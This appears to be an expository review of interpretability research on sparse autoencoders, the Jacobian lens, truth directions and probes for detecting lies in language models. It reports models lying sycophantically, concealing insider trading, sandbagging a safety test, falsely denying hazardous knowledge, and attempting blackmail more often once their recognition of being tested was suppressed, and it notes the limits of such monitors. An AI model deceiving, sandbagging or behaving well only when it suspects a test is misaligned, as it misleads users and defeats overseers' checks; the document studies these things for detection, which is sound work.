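This test measures specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, but not how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose a "bridge" feature is active on 200 of 1,000 passages about bridges and on nothing else. Its specificity is perfect, but a search that relied on it would miss 80% of the passages about bridges. Detecting these misses requires passages that someone has already labeled.

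### Splitting, absorption and other problems

A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for bridges may become separate features for particular bridges. Both levels of detail can be useful, so the split isn't necessarily an error. But Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, so no dictionary size gives a natural, complete list of a model's features.

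A more serious problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for words that start with S, and its second is 1 only for the word "short". Most S-words then give (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses both to rebuild "short", at a total strength of 2. If (0.71, 0.71) replaces (0, 1), the autoencoder can use the new direction alone, at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favors the second pair of directions. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short".

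Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in autoencoders trained on real language models (*A Is for Absorption*, 2024). The specificity test can't detect it, because the feature is still active only on S-words. As a remedy, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) proposed training nested dictionaries, in which a small inner dictionary must rebuild the activations by itself. If the inner dictionary has no direction for "short", its S feature has to be active on that word too.

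Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries had about 131,000 features each but shared only about 30% of them. Yao and colleagues point out that sparsity reduces the number of possible dictionaries but generally leaves more than one. They also show that the learned dictionary depends on the scale of the coordinates. If we stretched one coordinate tenfold, an error in it would count a hundred times as much, and training could favor different directions.

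The autoencoder also loses information. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest could be noise, rare features or structure that doesn't fit a sparse sum of directions. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

### Comparisons with plain probes

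If autoencoder features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from them should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built from the features sometimes beat ordinary probing methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

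Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the original activations worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts, while probes that used a few autoencoder features generalized less well. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoder features were also much worse than linear probes at detecting concepts in AxBench.

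One likely reason is that a plain probe can already use any direction in the dictionary, as well as any information the autoencoder left out. The comparisons favor the plain probe, but they cover only cases where someone has already named the concept and labeled examples of it.

Autoencoders remain more useful for exploration, when researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers can also use their features to trace circuits, because a diagram of interacting features is easier to read than one of individual neurons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders to survey the representations inside Claude models. It found, for example, a feature for the variable in a loop that counts down and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe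 for either. The paper calls autoencoders an imperfect but useful "first-pass tool".

### A dictionary of words the model could say

The same study's main method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), avoids the labeling problem by building a dictionary with one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider", either immediately or later in the text.

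A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in each number of one vector affects each number of another. For layer l, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t),

where h(l, t) is the activation for token t and t′ is the same token or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 prompts. The direction for a token w is then

v(w) = J(l)ᵀγ(w),

where γ(w) is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. The dot product of an activation and v(w) estimates the activation's average effect on the score for w.

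Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one context and by 1 in another, its average effect is 1.5. If it raises the score by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the average is 0, so the direction doesn't affect the lens's score for "spider".

There are more tokens than dimensions, so if any combination were allowed, these directions could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding up a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum. This part never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they tested, the lens gave meaningful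 readings from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the activation's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

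On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the intermediate step, and that the swap didn't work just because the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8".

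Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They built concept vectors without using the lens, split each one into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. One task had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other used two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
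|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second. The remainder's success rate on the two-step questions fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space in later layers. The share of variance an autoencoder explains may therefore be a poor guide to how much important information it keeps.

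The researchers built the lens from directions that affect the output, which partly explains why those directions affect it more than the remainder does. A difference between tasks is harder to explain this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore represent the language in some other way for ordinary writing.

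The swaps were less reliable for some concepts. In a test with several questions about each item, swapping one country for another worked in 42 of 48 cases, while swapping one number word for another never worked at the standard strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match how it represents numbers.

### What the workspace claim covers

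According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the human brain run separately and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, because the model can report the J-space's contents, control them to some extent, and use them for many different tasks.

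They tested this more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. With the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance on classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed. But performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, dropped sharply, so Anthropic's plain-language summary is too simple when it lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

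The claim is about what the representations do. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences, and they don't claim that it has the full architecture the theory attributes to the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input, and information passes through its layers once per token instead of circulating in loops.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic says it invited outside experts to comment on the claim, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that the study changed during their discussions with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on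 an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The lens could help people monitor models, since it sometimes shows a model's assessment that the output doesn't mention. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing and fiction. Recognizing the test had therefore contributed to its good behavior.

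But the J-lens can't rule out a hidden plan. It has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a misaligned behavior could become automatic through practice and bypass the J-space, much as writing in Spanish did in their experiment.

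## Truth and lying: one direction or many

One direction would be enough to check whether a model tells the truth, even without a complete list of the model's features, if it separated true statements from false ones on every subject and in every wording. Researchers have found directions that come close for simple facts. How well those directions work beyond simple facts depends on the wording, the layer, and the preceding text.

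### The case for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early truth classifier, which *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes as a neural network with three hidden layers that reads activations from OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth to make sure it hadn't just learned about particular topics. Its high accuracy suggested that the models represent truth, but a nonlinear classifier can't show that they represent it as a direction.

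In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in the Llama 2 models, using simple true and false statements about facts the models had very likely learned. To choose which activations to study, they gave the 13B model a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether this was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt made "TRUE" more likely. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth at the end of the statement, because the city's name probably carried only the identity of the city and the end of the prompt already carried the model's answer.

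The top two principal components of these activations separated true statements from false ones within each dataset, and the first component for statements about cities also did so in several other datasets. Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false by changing activations along the directions they found. The direction found by difference of means affected the output more than the one found by logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate as probes.

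Such a direction might only measure how probable a text is. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable, and for statements like it, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text. The correlation was negative for negated statements, at −0.63 for those about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. A direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds therefore can't be measuring probability alone.

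### Truth and polarity

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed when they negated statements by inserting the word "not". They concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probe might be detecting how closely the terms in a statement are associated. "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both contain the same closely associated terms, but the first is true and the second is false. A direction that tracks close association would therefore work as a truth probe on affirmative statements and give reversed answers on negated ones.

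Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turn this into a model with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

h = μ + τ t(G) + τp t(P),

where μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity, t(G) is a general truth direction and t(P) is a polarity-sensitive one. The product τp is 1 for both statements that link Beijing to China, so close association would behave like t(P).

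Four points are enough to show how a probe can fail. Suppose μ is zero, t(G) = (1, 0) and t(P) = (0, 2):

| Statement | Activation | Projection onto (1, 2) | Projection onto (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

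The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). This direction separates those two statements but ranks the false negated statement above the true one. If the researcher trains on all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along t(G) and classifies all four correctly.

If t(P) is shortened to (0, 1), the affirmative direction is (1, 1) and both negated statements project to 0, so the probe can only guess. If it is shortened further to (0, 0.5), the affirmative direction also works on negated statements. As long as t(G) and t(P) are perpendicular, the result depends only on which is longer.

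In Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, Bürger and colleagues separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, along t(G) with an AUROC of 0.98. The direction also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", though the data used to fit it contained neither. Along t(P), the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

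Their detector finds a truth direction by least squares and a polarity direction by logistic regression, then classifies each statement from its projections onto the two (as described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, 2025). It was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that the model itself told in more realistic scenarios.

### Early layers, late layers and harder statements

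Bürger and colleagues studied only the 12th of 32 layers, because true and false statements were furthest apart there. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found all three outcomes of the four-point example at different depths.

Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4–10 and began to work only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in deeper layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's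 processing rather than a universal property.

Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same progression in Llama-2-13B. The axes for statements about cities and for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular and finally aligned in later layers. Larger models may also progress further. The axes for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements pointed in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model.

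*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Its test is lenient because it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper's probes transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

To find out why, Poulis and colleagues varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Truth directions for arithmetic, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, appeared much later in the model than those for single facts. Directions for statements that require counting, such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", also appeared much later. When the list had only two cities, the direction appeared early, presumably because the model can check two facts without counting. Transfer became much worse once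 a statement required a few steps.

Prompting the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the probe's direction and could improve the probe's transfer to other factual statements.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested more varied material, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from 2024. They used true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. One true fictional statement is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.

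Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so they counted *true* statements as lies.

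Probes trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four and to some existing tests of deception, but their AUROC on both new kinds of lying was only about 0.55. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score 0 and one that tracked the violation of the user's expectations would score 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that probes trained on one domain don't find it. They propose that models have a spectrum of truth directions, some that work in every domain, some in a few and some in only one. To isolate the most specific ones, they removed the directions that worked across domains. The remaining directions were accurate in their own domain and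 close to chance elsewhere.

The joint probe's success doesn't prove that the model has a single general feature. Suppose factual statements have activations (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while answers to a supposed expert have (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe along either axis classifies one kind of example correctly but does no better than chance on the other. A joint probe along (1, 1) classifies both correctly, even though the model stores two separate features.

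Ying and colleagues consider this explanation because of their steering results. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since the odds of the correct answer rose by only about 5% or fell by about 7%. The test also favors directions found with factual data. The general direction partly reflects sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more.

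### Which probes transfer?

Other researchers had found that truth probes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which seems to suggest separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide, because their activations varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly along the other dimensions and still give the same answers. They therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

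cos(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw).

For example, let two probes have directions u = (1, 3) and w = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes the probes look opposed. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate, a variance of 0.01 along the second and no correlation between the two, the weighted cosine is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, so the probes mostly agree on the data.

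The weighted cosine predicted probe transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The improvement shows that nearly perpendicular probes don't imply unrelated representations of truth. But the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is almost perfect there, so any probe that closely matches its scores must also do well. Using the weighted cosine to predict transfer to a new domain would require labels from that domain.

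Chat training may be one reason for the poor transfer to sycophancy. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8B model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the shift and the increased sycophancy could also have a common cause.

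### When the meaning changes during a conversation

A direction that works on isolated questions may stop working after a few exchanges. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They followed each yes-no question with both possible answers and fitted a probe to distinguish factual answers from nonfactual ones. For a set of questions, they then calculated

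margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the nonfactual answer],

which becomes negative if the probe mostly ranks the answers the wrong way round.

Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the factual one, so Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data for the main experiments. The probe then had to identify factual answers both with and without the instruction.

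They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
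|---|---|---|
| General facts (both conversations) | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra conversation is the clearer test, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness.

The evidence suggests that this is role-play more than a change in what the model believes. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories about similar claims had a much smaller effect. The probe may therefore measure what is true according to the speaking character. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same ambiguity about CCS.

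The change was slightly weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They read activations after the answer, so they couldn't easily check whether those representations had caused the answer. In separate experiments, steering along one direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

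### Four things a lie detector might track

People often describe truth probes as lie detectors, but a false statement isn't always a lie. A detector could respond to whether the statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether someone told the model to lie, or whether the model means to deceive. Ordinary cases can have any of several combinations:

| Case | Is it true? | Does the model represent it as true? | Did someone ask for a lie? | Does the model mean to deceive? |
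|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| A villain's lie in a story the user requested | No | No | Yes | No |
| A false sales claim, made to reach a target | No | No | No | Yes |
| A true but misleading answer that hides a fault | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A detector of false statements would flag the sincere mistake and miss the misleading answer, while a detector of intent to deceive would do the reverse. Intent is the hardest of the four to label because researchers usually have to infer it from a situation that gives the model a reason to deceive.

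### Probes for the intent to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) aimed to detect strategic deception rather than factual errors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Goldowsky-Dill's group used contrasting instructions like those in Zou and colleagues' honesty template, each followed by the same factual statement as the model's reply. They trained a logistic regression probe on the reply's activations to classify which instruction came before it. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe had no access to the end of the statement.

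This probe's training labels record only whether the prompt asked for deception. A statement's truth is the same under both instructions, so it can't help the probe predict the label. Even so, the probe scored AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on different material, such as responses from a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test, so it must have learned more than the wording of the instruction. However, it also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

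Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, varying the instructions, statements, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They take this as a sign that the probes capture deceptive intent. But the choice of instruction would matter just as much if the probes tracked how a model represents a particular instruction to deceive. The result shows that the statements contribute little, but not which of these two explanations is right.

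With the original instructions, the probe was poor at detecting some kinds of deception in Gemma. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to contradict information it has. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK to 0.697.

Across ten datasets, the original instructions averaged 0.689. The best single replacement, which Natarajan and colleagues chose on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the test scores to choose. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore did distinguish honest from deceptive responses, but it was difficult to find a direction that did so across datasets.

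### Role-play under the same instructions

If honest answers always follow one prompt and lies always follow another, a lie detector can succeed just by recognizing the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to rule this out. The test uses 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered about 100 questions for each of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and answered the same questions again as a normal assistant.

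One dataset labels a statement a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the persona the model is playing would believe it. The reason is practical, since a user sees the same falsehood whether or not the persona believes it. The dataset includes only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so it can't show whether a detector tracks factual truth or the assistant's usual view.

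They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also created tests for particular shortcuts. In the test for compliance, the model had to give its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth would prefer the wrong answer. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

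| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
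| The study's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe did well on replies to separate prompts but worse than chance on replies to the same prompt. The reason may be that the statements inserted in its training data were true, so they fit the honest instruction but not the dishonest one. A probe could separate the two cases by whether the reply followed the instruction.

Compliance can't fully explain the failures, though. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies had the worst compliance score in the table but still reached 0.901 with the same persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding features probably remain.

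They trained their new probe on affirmative and negated facts, and on questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, which made the true answer both improbable and disobedient. They designed this data to stop the probe from treating the probable or obedient answer as the true one, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained none of those personas. All the tests used single replies, so they don't show whether the probe would still work during a gradual change of character like the ones Lampinen and colleagues studied.

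### When truth and the required answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can push a probe's score far below chance. Such a score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

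For allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could learn to track either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true bit on those trials has an AUROC of exactly 1 − a for the required answer.

This problem has the same structure as the problem of truth and polarity. Allies correspond to affirmative statements, rivals to negated ones, and the direction for the required answer to Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction.

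Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the true bit. These probes had about twice as many training examples, including labeled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating truth from the required answer.

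The prompt stated the bit, so the successful probes may just have read a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model that he instructed to deceive, probes trained on both groups were at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. In this version, no model learned to deceive reliably through rewards.

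He found a related problem with training a new probe for every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B played a simpler version of the game under 14 sets of instructions. A single fixed probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials, but new ally-trained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which can look like a large change inside the model. For one set of instructions, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both classified the ally trials perfectly.

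Steering produced little evidence that the reward-trained Gemma used the direction that gave the perfect score. Adding this direction at a range of strengths made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The experiments therefore separate truth from the required answer, but they can't establish what the model believes or intends.

### Lies about knowledge

Liars' Bench, from Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark meant to separate lies from sincere mistakes. It defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better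 than chance when the threshold let them flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it previously answered correctly. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40 and got an AUROC of 0.936, but at the 1% threshold their probe caught none of the 139 lies.

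Even the score of 0.936 is only slightly better than a simple rule based on wording can achieve. Flagging every denial of knowledge catches 125 of the 139 lies and wrongly flags only 135 of 2,000 honest answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.916. The wording affects activations so much that some random directions also do well. Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 of them and found that the middle 95% of their AUROCs extended up to 0.926. A score must therefore exceed 0.926, not just 0.5, to be good evidence of a direction for lying.

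They tested two kinds of direction that don't require labeled lies. The first, a persona direction, is the average activation for deceptive roles minus the average for honest ones. They took this approach from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* and added roles that deny knowing things. On Llama, the extended direction averaged 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. On Qwen 2.5 72B, it did worse than those probes, at 0.453 against 0.559.

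The knowledge direction was calculated using two sets of questions written by another AI model, Claude Opus. The tested model could answer the 60 questions in one set, and nobody could answer the 60 in the other, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same denials of knowledge were inserted after every question, and these denials were false only for the answerable questions. The direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones.

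The most direct test compared lies and honest denials with the same wording:

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

On Llama, how well the persona direction did on these lies depended on how the reply was worded. The knowledge direction beat random directions on three models, though only narrowly on Qwen. The Gemma test included only 34 lies, too few to be conclusive. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.779, not clearly different from the knowledge direction's 0.793.

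The lies and the honest denials were also responses to different questions, so topic could explain part of the result. Of the four things a detector might track, what the model represents as true is the closest match for the knowledge direction. This direction measures whether the model knows an answer. If it does, its denial of knowing is false, but the measurement doesn't explain why the model made that denial.

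When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model. They also retrospectively compared the sum of the persona and knowledge directions with 30 entries from a lie-detection competition. On the eight datasets they could use, the sum averaged 0.657 and would have placed 16th. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth.

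In the competition's track for methods with access to a model's internals, the winning entry based its score on the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) similarly reports that asking a censored model to classify its own response was a strong baseline. Asking takes another run of the model for each response, whereas a linear probe needs only a dot product with activations the model has already computed.
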